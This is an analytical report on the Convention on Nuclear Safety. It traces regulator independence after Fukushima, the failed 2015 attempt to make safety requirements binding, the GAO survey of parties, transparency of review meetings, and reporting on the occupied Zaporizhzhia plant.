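The parties to the Convention held an extraordinary meeting in Vienna in August 2012 to consider the lessons of the accident. They revised the guidelines for national reports and for the review, and set up a working group on making the Convention more effective and transparent. They also agreed on voluntary objectives for strengthening safety, including effectively independent regulators and regular IAEA missions. They left proposals for binding rules to later negotiations.

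Japan abolished NISA the following month. Its replacement, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), belongs to the environment ministry, which, unlike METI, does not have the task of promoting nuclear power. The NRA also took over reporting to the other parties, starting with its *National Report of Japan for the Sixth Review Meeting* (2013). A new law gave the NRA the power to require back-fitting, which Japan had declined to introduce after the 2008 review.

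The IAEA sent another regulatory review mission in January 2016. It lasted 12 days, twice as long as the one in 2007. It also covered research reactors, radioactive waste and emergency preparedness, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). FluxEnergie's *IAEA Mission Says Japan's Regulatory Body Made Fast Progress, Sees Challenges Ahead* reports that the team found the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence.

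Praise from an IAEA mission is weak evidence by itself, since the 2007 team was also satisfied with the regulator's independence. The change of ministry is better evidence. This time Japan also hosted the follow-up mission, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that the mission's leader saw "considerable headway".

### Why peer review left NISA where it was

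*A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs 2015) concludes that in retrospect Japan does not appear to have upheld Article 8, and that the Convention had no means to compel it to. This suggests one explanation for the failure, which is that the other parties saw the weakness but could not force Japan to correct it. They did lack that power, but the documents do not show that they used the milder tools they had, such as giving Japan a Challenge on independence and asking about it again three years later. The explanation fits back-fitting much better, because there the reviewers did name the issue, Japan said no, and the process had no further step available before the accident.

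On independence, the documents better support the view that the review was too polite or too general. The parties recognised in 2008 that some countries had a problem, but described it so generally that no particular country had to respond. Japan could report action on the issue in 2010 without changing anything important, which would have been much harder if the summary had named Japan.

It is less clear whether politeness also explains the 2007 mission's finding. Washington had warned that reviewers who are themselves regulators might go easy on their colleagues, and the team's suggestion about the law was gentle. The IAEA also describes such missions as "neither an inspection nor an audit", which does little to encourage harsh verdicts. But the team may have believed that separate offices within one ministry were enough. In that case the problem was a vague standard, and blunter reviewers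 would have reached the same conclusion.

Canada's case suggests another reason why Japan escaped criticism. When a government publicly overrules its regulator, reviewers have a specific event to ask about. A national report will contain no comparable event if the regulator gives way quietly or never proposes a measure its ministry would dislike, so reviewers who wait for an open conflict will tend to miss the least independent regulators.

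Japan's history offers some support for a more pessimistic view, that no treaty review could have worked faster than the country's domestic politics. In 1999 an accident at a nuclear fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers, and the NSC's staff then grew from 20 to 92. After the TEPCO scandal of 2002, the government tightened the law and created a new organisation to help with inspections. After Fukushima, the government replaced NISA within 18 months. No change on that scale followed a finding by Japan's peers.

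However, this does not show that a clear finding would have been useless, because Japan never received one at any of the three review meetings (2002, 2005 and 2008) between NISA's creation and the accident. A direct statement that NISA should leave METI might have helped Japanese critics of the arrangement, though Sweden's long wait for a skills strategy suggests that it might also have achieved nothing for years. Those critics could have expected little help from NISA, because it wrote the national reports and had just assured the other parties that it was independent.

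## The failed attempt to make safety requirements binding, 2013 to 2015

Japan replaced its regulator within 18 months of the Fukushima accident, but the Convention still let each government decide how far to upgrade its older reactors. In 2011 several governments tried to change this by proposing compulsory reviews by foreign experts and compulsory IAEA standards. When other states resisted, Switzerland proposed adding a safety objective for new and existing plants to Article 18. The parties could not agree on the amendment, and in February 2015 they instead adopted a declaration with many of the same ideas but no legal force.

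### Why some governments wanted compulsory reviews

The IAEA runs separate peer review missions for plant design, plant operation and regulators' work. The visiting experts write recommendations for the host country, but according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*, the agency cannot send a mission uninvited.

The host can therefore choose never to invite a mission, postpone a visit, as Japan did before the accident, or not act on the advice. In June 2011 the Swiss energy minister, Leuthard, asked other governments why they would not make reviews mandatory if they trusted their own authorities and welcomed visitors, according to Swissinfo's *Energy minister explains nuclear exit to G20* (2011).

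Ministers at an IAEA conference later that month received two detailed plans, one in a working paper by Switzerland (2011) and the other from Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA.

| | Switzerland's plan | Amano's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | A review of each plant's operation every ten years, and of its design at start-up and before any extension of its life | A review of one plant in ten over about three years, chosen at random |
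| Regulators | One mission every ten years | Encouragement to invite missions |
| Reports | Public, except for confidential information | Available to all IAEA member states |
| Follow-up | Deadlines for carrying out recommendations, then a return visit | A return visit |
| Legal basis | A protocol to the Convention | Each state's consent in advance, with no change to any treaty |

Amano thought it unrealistic to review all 440 of the world's reactors within a few years. He expected random selection to work as an incentive, because every operator would know its plant might be next. But at that rate a plant would have waited about 30 years on average for a review, so most of the benefit would have had to come from operators preparing for a review that might never happen.

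Switzerland's plan was stricter, but it too relied on the opinion of other states. If a country did not carry out the recommendations, the head of the IAEA would inform the other member states, and the plan had no further step. The visits were "compulsory" in that a government could not refuse them, but the visitors could not close a plant.

In *Statement by the Director-General, State Atomic Energy Corporation "Rosatom", S.V.Kirienko* (2011), the head of Russia's state nuclear company proposed amending the Convention to make the IAEA safety standards a compulsory minimum for countries with nuclear power. Countries building their first plants would develop the necessary institutions with help from the reactor's supplier. Russia exports reactors, and some critics doubted its motives. In The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011), a Greenpeace campaigner said the initiative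 looked like public relations to calm opposition to nuclear power. That may be partly true, but the rule would also have applied to Russia's own plants.

Bunn, a Harvard expert interviewed for the same article, pointed out that the IAEA and others had reviewed the Fukushima site several times, yet its emergency plan turned out to be "completely inadequate". Compulsory missions would have stopped governments from avoiding review, but would not have made reviewers more critical than the 2007 team had been of Japan's regulator. The deadlines and return visits in the Swiss plan might have helped more, since Japan had not finished acting on some of that team's advice.

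### How the proposals became voluntary

China, India and the United States rejected compulsory reviews and standards as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs. The resistance soon affected the IAEA's Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, its main response to the accident. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reports that the third draft, dated 29 August 2011, placed more emphasis on the measures being voluntary after member states had commented on earlier versions. That September, the Swiss foreign ministry complained that the final plan kept the status quo on peer reviews and so added no real value (FDFA, 2011).

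Switzerland and Russia took their amendments to the extraordinary meeting of the parties in August 2012. The parties adopted neither. The IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) records that they passed both to their new working group. The group later proposed 42 measures for improving the review of national reports. Hans Wanner, then head of the Swiss regulator, said in ENSI's *We shall make every possible effort to ensure that nuclear power plants* that Switzerland fully supported the 42 measures but still wanted to amend the treaty.

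Some of the 2011 ideas survive in a weaker form. Under the IAEA guidelines of 2023, parties are "strongly encouraged" to include the results of peer review missions in their national reports, along with what they did about the recommendations. They should also describe any steps taken to publish the mission reports voluntarily, though a state that never invites a mission has nothing to report on either point.

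### The amendment to Article 18

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18, which covers the design and construction of plants. The Contracting Parties reproduce the text in their report on the 2015 conference. The paragraph's first sentence would have required states to have plants designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit its effects and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The controversial second sentence provided that the same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

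An earlier Swiss idea went further and would have barred building any more "Generation II" reactors, a loose term for an older family of designs. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, it was dropped in early discussions because the term was too ambiguous.

In their report of August 2012, the other parties had already agreed that plants "should" meet almost the same objectives as those in the amendment, and that regulators should apply these objectives to existing plants. Switzerland mainly wanted to change "should" to "shall" and move the text from a meeting report into the treaty. The dispute was therefore much more about whether governments would accept a legal duty to work towards safe plants than about what a safe plant looks like.

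### The case for a binding objective

Wanner argued that the Convention covered the safety of existing plants only in very general terms. He wanted every country to be required to report every three years on its efforts to improve them, so that the others could discuss those efforts openly. Article 6 requires improvements but gives reviewers no objective for judging what a state has left undone. Reviewers asked Japan a general question about back-fitting. With a stated objective, they could have asked how much land a severe accident at a given plant could contaminate and what the operator was doing to reduce that area.

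Upgrade spending after Fukushima gives some support to this argument. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reports that Électricité de France was spending about 10 billion euros ($13 billion at the time) on extra safety features for 59 reactors, while American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on around 100 reactors. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States.

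French operators had to build a "hardened core" at each plant, with reinforced bunkers for back-up power and additional emergency cooling. American operators relied mainly on portable generators and reserves of cooling equipment. Both countries were parties to the Convention and were responding to the same accident, so the Convention's general principles evidently allowed very different conclusions about what was necessary.

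The figures do not show that French plants became safer than American ones, let alone seven times safer. Portable equipment is cheap and can be useful in situations that nobody planned for. Hibbs describes a long-standing difference in approach. European governments had required plant owners to upgrade continually when regulated electricity markets made the cost easier to bear. American companies in competitive markets had made fewer expensive design changes and used cheaper measures, which their regulator considered effective. An objective based on results, such as avoiding long-term contamination, could in principle have allowed either approach, but somebody would have had to judge whether portable pumps achieved it.

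### The case against it

The objection that attracted most attention was about old reactors. Hibbs reports that countries with older plants, including the United States, expected to have to close some of them because adding the features of a modern design would be far too expensive and in some cases impossible. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a senior State Department official as saying, "You are trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen." The official thought that anyone who wanted a new car should buy one.

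This was probably a worst-case reading of the amendment, which required only "appropriate" improvements. A government could have argued that a modest upgrade was appropriate for a 40-year-old plant, and nobody could have overruled that government because the Convention has no court. But the same vagueness weakens the case for the amendment, because a government that wanted to do very little could easily have defended that choice.

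Some opponents objected that a duty to upgrade would leave unclear what operators had to do, according to ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. The parties would have had to settle this later, and companies that sold reactors had a stake in the answer. Westinghouse's AP1000 is designed to keep a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian models have a "core catcher" beneath it. Each company urged its government to ensure that the new rules did not favour a competitor's design.

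It is hard to tell how much of the American opposition was about money. Wanner said that many countries feared the huge cost of upgrading old plants. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the American regulator, told two senators in an NRC letter (2014) that media reports of opposition based on the cost of upgrades were "not correct". Bloomberg reports a slightly different American concern, that the amendment would make the United States look less serious about safety to other countries and so harm its nuclear industry. If that was the main worry, Macfarlane's denial could be accurate even though commercial interests mattered a good deal.

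The opponents had a better argument than cost, since the Convention's guidelines can change at a single meeting, while an amendment takes years to ratify. In *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the American delegate, Kang (2015), pointed out that the parties had already put lessons from Fukushima into new guidelines in April 2014, with immediate effect. In *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), a senior American official said that ratification would have distracted the parties from getting every country to take full part in the review. Some diplomats also feared that a more punitive treaty would put off countries already reluctant to submit to it.

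This repeated the bargain of 1994, when negotiators accepted weaker duties so that the states with the most worrying reactors would join. The argument for weaker duties was less convincing 20 years later, because those states had already joined and could have stayed in without ratifying the amendment. They might have taken part less willingly, but it is more likely that members would simply have had different duties under the treaty.

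### The votes and ratifications an amendment needs

Article 32 sets out the procedure, and a copy of the treaty published by the Czech Chamber of Deputies gives the thresholds:

1. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting at a review meeting can send a proposal to a diplomatic conference, which must meet within a year.
2. The conference must make every effort to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of all the parties can adopt the amendment.
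3. Three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it before it takes effect, and it binds only those that have done so.

With 77 parties in 2015, the Swiss amendment needed about 52 votes and then about 58 ratifications. Any party that stayed away would in effect have counted against it, because the ratification threshold covers all parties, not just those attending. Hibbs compares it with an amendment to a treaty on protecting nuclear material, adopted in 2005. Ten years later, too few parties to that treaty had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

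Switzerland cleared the first step at the spring 2014 review meeting. In ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), Wanner said the delegation had won over hesitant parties by explaining the procedure to them. The Americans complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling a vote.

By October 2014 Russia and Canada had also signalled their opposition. Russia had proposed binding standards of its own three years earlier, so it probably wasn't objecting simply to binding rules. It may have minded the cost of upgrading its older plants, or losing control over what the rules would be. Diplomats told Bloomberg that China and India gave the Europeans some support because better safety features cost less in a new reactor than in an old one. Wanner later named both countries among those whose consent the amendment needed to achieve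 much. Perhaps they preferred its first sentence, which covered new plants, to its second, which covered existing ones.

An informal working group met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015 to prepare the conference. Its chair was Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and later head of the IAEA. The group's members thought the conference should decide by consensus, and the conference agreed. This effectively gave every party a veto, although the treaty would have allowed a vote.

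Wanner thought that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive. The countries willing to support the amendment mostly had no nuclear plants or, like France and Switzerland, already had similar requirements in national law. If they had won, they would have bound themselves to do what they were already doing, while reactors in the United States, China and India would not have been covered. This argument against calling a vote is persuasive, and it also suggests that the amendment had little chance of changing the plants it was aimed at once the largest nuclear countries decided not to ratify it.

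### The Vienna Declaration

Grossi proposed a declaration that every party could accept, and the conference adopted it by consensus on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains three principles:

1. Companies should site, design and build new plants to prevent accidents. If one happens, the plant should limit releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. It should avoid early releases, and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
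2. Existing plants should have comprehensive safety assessments at regular intervals throughout their lives, to find improvements that bring them closer to the same objective. Operators should make the "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in a timely manner.
3. National rules should take account of the relevant IAEA safety standards and, where appropriate, of good practices that the review meetings have identified.

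The principles guide the parties only "as appropriate" and create no legal duty. For new plants, they are in some ways more precise than the Swiss amendment, which did not mention early releases. For existing plants, they are weaker, because the amendment would have applied the objectives directly, while the Declaration uses them as a direction for improvement and lets cost and feasibility limit the improvements an operator makes. Article 6 was already binding on this point, so the Declaration made the aim clearer without adding much to the duty.

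Switzerland had more success on reporting. The parties decided that each national report should include an overview of the measures and plans for improving existing plants, starting with the reports for the 2017 review meeting. They also added to that meeting's agenda a peer review of the technical criteria that countries used to apply the principles. This is close to what Wanner had asked for in 2014, although it rests on a political commitment. The parties could also start at once, whereas an amendment might have taken a decade.

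The French regulator, then called ASN, wrote in *Diplomatic Conference of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2015) that the outcome did not live up to what was at stake after Fukushima and might lead to "two-tier nuclear safety in the world". Grossi had used almost the same phrase to argue for the Declaration, warning the conference against a "two tiered" system. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (2015), Berdennikov welcomed that the parties had avoided a split. ASN was worried about unequal safety at the plants, while Grossi and Berdennikov were worried about unequal obligations in the treaty. The Declaration kept the treaty obligations equal, but it largely left national governments to deal with differences in plant safety.

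### What later review meetings did with the principles

At their 2023 meeting, the parties reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration's principles and agreed that these should continue to guide their work. The introduction to the 2023 reporting guidelines mentions the Declaration's adoption. Switzerland still treats the Declaration as a separate subject, and the draft of its latest national report by ENSI (2025) includes about three pages on how the country carries it out.

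The Contracting Parties wrote one paragraph about the Declaration in their 2026 Summary Report. They recalled what they had agreed in 2023 and added that national reports "confirmed continued alignment with these principles". They did not say how many countries had improved an existing plant, or whether any had decided that an improvement was not reasonably practicable.

This is weak evidence that the principles have changed anything, because the governments were describing their own performance and were unlikely to say they were out of alignment. A more useful summary would have listed the main upgrades that countries had promised in earlier reports and noted which were complete. That would not have required a new treaty, since the Declaration already asks each party to report its plans for existing plants.

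### The European Union's binding version

In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, the European Union put a similar objective into binding law. Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which revised the EU's nuclear safety directive, required operators to strengthen existing plants as well as new ones. ASN considered the Convention's objectives weaker than the directive's, even after the Declaration. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that American and Russian officials thought imposing the EU's standards everywhere would be divisive.

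The EU has two tools that the Convention lacks. If a member state does not carry out the directive, the European Commission can start infringement proceedings, which can end in court. The directive also added peer reviews in which countries all examine the same topic, providing a comparison across countries that the Convention's Country Groups do not make. The parties to the Convention could copy these reviews fairly easily, because they could choose a common topic without giving anyone the power to punish them.

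The EU comes closest to a test of peer review backed by enforcement, but the effect of enforcement is hard to isolate. According to Wanner, members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association were already applying requirements like those in the Swiss amendment by early 2014, before the revised directive existed. France's regulator was describing its hardened core to the Americans in the same month that the EU adopted the directive, so the directive cannot have prompted that work. Governments that agree on a standard can make it binding much more easily, and they would probably have done much of the work anyway.

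Better evidence would be an upgrade that a government or operator resisted, then carried out because of a topical review or a case brought by the Commission. Even that would be only a partial guide for the Convention, because EU members had accepted a common court and body of law for many other reasons before they agreed on reactor safety. The United States, Russia, China and India have no such arrangement with one another.

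## What member states say the Convention achieves, and how much the public can see

After the Swiss amendment failed, the Convention still relied on reports and discussion, so the case for it depends on whether these change anything. The most thorough study of this question is a 2010 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), published before the Fukushima accident and based mainly on the parties' own opinions of the treaty. Most of the parties that replied were pleased with the treaty, and most wanted to keep the public out of the review meetings.

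### How GAO questioned the parties

From October to December 2009, GAO surveyed the 64 parties for which the Convention was then in force. Half of them completed the survey, 19 with nuclear power and 13 without. GAO also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not completed the survey, so it had the views of 40 parties in all.

The response rate was only 50%, but the 32 parties that replied ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. GAO promised not to identify them, but a few can be identified from reactor counts. The countries that did not reply had at most 33 reactors between them, and Japan alone had 54, so Japan must have replied.

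GAO compared the parties that replied to its questionnaire with those that didn't, and found the two groups well balanced by region, length of membership, number of plants and European Union membership. But this comparison can't show whether parties that liked the Convention were more willing to reply.

### What the parties told GAO

| Subject | Answers from the 32 parties |
|---|---|
| Whether the Convention helps to strengthen nuclear safety | Nearly all called it very or somewhat useful |
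| Communication about reactor safety | More than half said the Convention had "greatly" improved it |
| Quality of national reports over ten years | Three-quarters said it had improved |
| Lack of performance metrics | Half said it limited the Convention's usefulness |
| Money and staff for review meetings | Half said shortages had limited their attendance |
| Sending people to every Country Group | More than three-quarters said shortages had prevented it |
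| Letting the public observe review meetings | About two-thirds were probably or definitely against it |

The parties most often credited the Convention's duties to set up a sound legal framework with a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report every three years. American officials told GAO that regulators and operators have to think about even routine procedures when they know foreign colleagues will read about them.

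Representatives of China and Pakistan said the Convention had helped make their regulators more independent and effective. This would be a major achievement, given what happened in Japan, but GAO does not describe what either country changed. Russian officials said that Russia and Finland were using contacts made at review meetings to develop a system for improving communication between their plant operators.

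The clearest link between a review and a decision comes from the United States. In response to other parties' questions about its report for the 2008 meeting, it agreed only to discuss with state governments and plant operators the costs and benefits of stricter radiation limits for workers and the public.

In the former Soviet bloc, it is especially hard to separate the Convention's effect from that of foreign aid. The United States and 20 other donors had contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors, and some of the American money went to strengthening regulators. Those regulators would probably have improved somewhat without the review meetings.

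GAO also reported a case where peer review had achieved less than a stronger incentive. Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type, which Western experts considered the most dangerous, and its regulators said the upgrades were adequate. The European Union had made closing unsafe reactors a condition of membership, and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had shut down eight. The State Department objected, correctly, that the Convention was never meant to close reactors, but EU membership evidently mattered far more to those three governments than the opinion of other delegations.

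The review is cheap. The IAEA estimated that the 2008 meeting cost it nearly $118,000, and the two American agencies involved spent about $725,000 on preparing and taking part. These are rough estimates, but at that price even a small improvement in safety would justify the expense.

### How much weight the answers deserve

The study's main weakness is that governments were judging a treaty they had joined and a process they ran. In parts of the questionnaire, GAO asked for "overall impressions" of how the Convention had influenced most parties, which made it easy to answer generously without having a particular plant in mind. GAO did not check the answers against safety records.

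The questionnaire also asked how likely the 2008 reports were to acknowledge problems. This was one of the survey's most useful questions, but GAO's main report does not give the answers. GAO says most parties thought the reports were likely to revisit safety issues from the previous meeting in enough detail for others to judge the response. That finding seems to rest on a narrower question about whether reports avoided repeating omissions that reviewers had noted before.

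Japan completed the survey less than a year and a half before the Fukushima accident. Its answers are confidential, but the general satisfaction among the parties gave no indication that Japan's regulator lacked independence. Parties can sincerely find a review useful even if it misses a problem that serious.

Nobody seems to have published a later survey of the parties on this scale. This is a serious gap, because the parties have changed the review a good deal since 2010. The survey of procedures they ordered in April 2026 is unlikely to fill it.

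### The attempt to add performance metrics

A performance metric is a measure that everyone calculates in the same way, so that readers can follow it over time and perhaps compare countries. GAO gave the example of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which publishes indicators in 11 areas, including industrial accidents and unplanned automatic shutdowns. The Convention requires no similar indicators. A quarter of the parties surveyed said they used metrics to measure their own progress, but some were referring to comparisons of their work with the results of IAEA missions, which are useful but not really metrics.

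GAO recommended that the United States encourage other parties to include metrics in their national reports. The State Department generally agreed, but warned that it would be hard to find metrics that meant the same thing in so many countries and to get every party to accept them.

The Slovak and American reports showed that the first of these concerns is reasonable for counts of reported events. Using those counts would also reward a country for reporting less. The concern applies less to unplanned shutdowns, which are harder to hide and which operators were already counting in a common format.

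The NRC (2010) wrote to congressional leaders that July to say that it agreed with the recommendation. It planned to propose that parties add "supplemental information" that could help measure progress, which was vaguer than what GAO had asked for. GAO later recorded what happened to the idea:

- In April 2011 the United States submitted a proposal on metrics to the review meeting. Fukushima had happened only weeks before, and discussion of the accident took up all the time of the working group that was due to consider it.
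- In 2012 another country made a similar proposal, but the parties did not reach consensus.
- In 2013 the working group set up after the accident left metrics off its list of topics for the 2014 review meeting.

Fukushima explains why the idea of metrics failed in 2011, but not why it failed in 2013, when the working group was looking for ways to make the Convention more effective. Half of the parties surveyed had said that the lack of metrics was a limitation, but it is much easier for a party to acknowledge this than to agree to be measured. Because the parties decide by consensus, a few objections could have blocked metrics.

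GAO nevertheless closed its recommendation as "implemented". It had asked American officials only to encourage the use of metrics, and they had done so.

### What Article 27 keeps confidential

Article 27 lets parties withhold information that their national laws protect. If a party shares such information and marks it as protected, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose it was shared for. The debates on national reports are confidential even if nobody discusses protected information.

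The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) allows only the parties' delegations to attend Country Group sessions, and the secretariat makes no voice recordings of those sessions. The secretariat does record the plenary sessions, where all the parties meet, but only the parties can obtain the recordings. The Country Review Reports also go only to the parties.

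The parties have opened the least sensitive sessions to outsiders. French officials suggested to GAO in 2009 that the media be allowed into the opening and closing sessions. By April 2013 the IAEA guidelines admitted journalists to the opening session and the part of the final session in which the parties adopt their Summary Report. In 2026 the parties also arranged to webcast both. A Norwegian official had suggested admitting some non-governmental organisations as observers, but the rules still reserve that status for intergovernmental organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot watch any discussion of a particular country's reactors.

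Article 27 does not make national reports secret, and each country can publish its own. In their reporting guidelines, published by the IAEA, the parties also encourage countries to publish the questions they receive and the answers they give, without naming the countries that asked. Slovakia did this in 2026. The Country Review Reports for Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland are also public.

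What the public learns about a review therefore depends mostly on the country under review. The Lithuanian regulator VATESI wrote in its announcement about the 2026 meeting that Lithuania had presented its transparency and public engagement as an area of good performance. Without the Country Review Report, readers can't tell whether the other countries agreed.

### From voluntary to automatic publication

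For the first four review meetings, countries that wanted their reports on the IAEA's public website had to arrange it themselves. GAO counted how many did:

| Review meeting | Parties due to report | Reports on the public site | Parties with answers on the public site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 | 3 |
| 2002 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 | 6 |
| 2008 | 60 | 26 | 5 |

In the published version of its study, GAO puts the number of parties that had posted reports for 2008 at 26, in both the text and the chart. A text-only version for readers with visual impairments gives 26 in the text but 28 in the description of the chart. The 28 is almost certainly a copying error, because GAO says that about 43% of the 60 parties had posted reports, or about 26.

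Japan was one of eight countries that posted their reports for the 2005 meeting but not for the 2008 meeting. It had also posted no answers to other parties' questions since 2002. The IAEA's public site therefore had neither Japan's report nor its answers for the last review meeting before Fukushima. Japan may have published some of this elsewhere, but Japanese critics of the regulator could not have used that site to find out whether other countries shared their concerns.

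Some gaps were probably oversights. The United States had not posted its answers on the IAEA site since 2002, although the NRC said it had always put them on its own website. GAO pointed out the omission to NRC officials on 15 March 2010, and two days later the answers were on the IAEA site.

For the 2014 meeting, 36 countries and Euratom published their reports. For the 2017 meeting, Euratom and all 78 countries then party to the Convention did so, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who presided over the 2017 meeting, had made transparency one of his main objectives.

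A change in the rules probably helped at least as much. The April 2013 guidelines contained no instruction for the secretariat to publish national reports. Under the November 2023 guidelines, the secretariat publishes each report within 90 days of the review meeting unless the country objects. The IAEA lists only one revision between these two, in January 2015, so the parties probably adopted the new rule then, in time for the 2017 meeting. A government's report is now published even if the government does nothing, and many governments that had never posted a report themselves evidently did not object.

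At the time of the 2026 meeting, only 12 of the new national reports were on the IAEA site, according to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The 12 included reports from France, Slovakia and Switzerland, but not from the United States or Britain. Some parties use national websites instead, as the UK government does for its *Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety Obligations*. The NRC published its edition of the American report only in the month after the meeting.

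The 90 days ended on 23 July 2026. By then the IAEA should have posted every report unless the party that submitted it had objected. It is unclear how many parties objected, but at most 85 could have, because 13 of the 98 never sent a report.

This timing limits what the public can do with the reports. An engineer or campaign group that noticed an omission in a report posted in July 2026 would have to wait for the next review, which ends in 2029. Twelve countries published sooner, so the delay is unnecessary, at least for countries willing to have their reports read during the review.

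### Does peer review need secrecy or an audience?

Supporters of secrecy argue that officials admit more in private. A regulator that publicly admits having too few inspectors may embarrass its government and alarm people living near a plant, but in a closed meeting it can ask foreign colleagues how they solved the same problem. Most of the parties that GAO consulted considered confidentiality critical to the review, and some said it had made their national reports more comprehensive. The State Department added that control over what becomes public had helped persuade countries to join. If so, the Convention could lose members by becoming more open, even if officials remained just as candid.

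The opposing argument is that peer pressure is too weak without public scrutiny. GAO cites experts on treaties of this kind who think publishing information about countries' progress can play a key role in getting them to comply. A country's own voters, journalists and members of parliament can keep asking about a problem between review meetings.

Publishing national reports does not seem to have deterred countries from joining the Convention. Every party's report for the 2017 meeting became public, and the Convention later grew from 79 parties to 98. This is only modest evidence, though. Seven countries joined between the last two review meetings, and all but Egypt had little to hide because they were not building nuclear plants.

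It is less clear whether publication has made the reports blander. Nobody seems to have compared reports written before and after the change. Publicity may explain why Slovakia's regulator named no systemic weaknesses in its published answers, although the regulator might have been just as cautious in private.

There is much less evidence about the debates, because outsiders can't compare what delegates say with what the groups write down. The parties described the 2026 discussions as "a lively and frank exchange of views", but they were again judging themselves. Secrecy was not enough to produce a reported Challenge about the independence of Japan's regulator, since Japan reported none after the closed review of 2008. If a delegate did raise the subject, confidentiality prevented anyone in Japan from using the criticism.

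Opening the debates to the public would therefore be risky. Publishing all the Country Review Reports would be less risky, because the country under review has already agreed to the findings and publication need not reveal what individual delegates said. Countries might bargain harder over the wording if they knew the public would read it, and some findings are already very mild. The parties could limit this risk by applying the rule for national reports, which are published after 90 days unless the country objects. Article 27 does not seem to prevent publication, since several Country Review Reports are already public.

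## The Zaporizhzhia plant and reviews between hostile states

A review that depends on consensus works best when the parties want to help one another. In March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in south-eastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, and Russia still holds it. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention and have since attended two review meetings, in March 2023 and April 2026.

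The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need electricity from outside the plant. Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation based in Norway, reports that a single backup line had supplied the plant since 24 March 2026. On 14 April, the second day of the review meeting, the plant lost all off-site power for an hour and a half. It lost off-site power again on 16 April, and a third time on 26 April, two days after the meeting ended.

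### Who reports on an occupied plant

The Convention's duties on regulation, staffing and event reporting fall on the state with jurisdiction over a plant. Article 2 defines a party's nuclear installations as the land-based civil power plants "under its jurisdiction". The Convention does not cover what happens when one state has licensed a plant and another has troops at the site.

Ukraine says that the plant still belongs to it but that it cannot carry out all its duties there. At both meetings, it told the other parties that it could fulfil its obligations only in part. In 2026 it said this was because it had lost control of one of its installations.

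Russia says the plant is Russian. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2025), it called the plant's return to the Russian nuclear industry "a long-established fact". It ruled out both running the plant jointly and handing control to Ukraine or any other country. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it would keep ensuring the plant's safety under national law and its international obligations, according to Sputnik Arabic.

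Russia also covered the plant in its national report for the 2026 meeting. Euratom and 26 EU states condemned this in a written statement, which Ukraine and ten other countries supported. The statement cited a UN General Assembly resolution of October 2022 that declared Russia's attempted annexation of the region invalid. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) confirms that the agency follows the same resolution.

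The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argues that only Ukraine may report on the plant under Article 4, and asks the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Article 4 covers the national laws and other measures a party needs to carry out its obligations, so the definition in Article 2 seems a better basis for this argument.

The European states could not easily accuse Russia of breaking the Convention's detailed rules, because if the plant is Ukrainian, the duties to inspect and staff it are Ukraine's too. Their statement therefore lists ten articles that Russia prevents Ukraine from fulfilling. It also accuses Russia of violating the objective in Article 1, a high level of nuclear safety worldwide, but that article requires no specific step.

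By its own account, Russia owes all the Convention's detailed duties at Zaporizhzhia, and the other parties could question it on each of them. But a government that asked Russia about the plant's cooling water might seem to accept Russia as the plant's rightful regulator. Governments can question Ukraine without this problem, but Ukraine has no access to the site.

### Event reports from a plant the regulator cannot enter

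The European statement mentions Article 19 only in connection with maintenance, procedures, technical support and operating limits. The occupation has also disrupted compliance with the article's requirements on reporting events and learning from them, which depend on an operator that knows what happened and a regulator that can check.

Ukraine's regulator received 21 event notifications in 2024, six fewer than the year before, according to the Ukrainian outlet 112.ua. It has to rely on outside reports to investigate events at Zaporizhzhia. UNN's *Ukraine does not have complete information about the situation* adds that the IAEA's reports on the plant lack the necessary data. The fall in notifications is therefore poor evidence that Ukraine's plants became safer, because the regulator has the least information about Zaporizhzhia, the plant in most danger.

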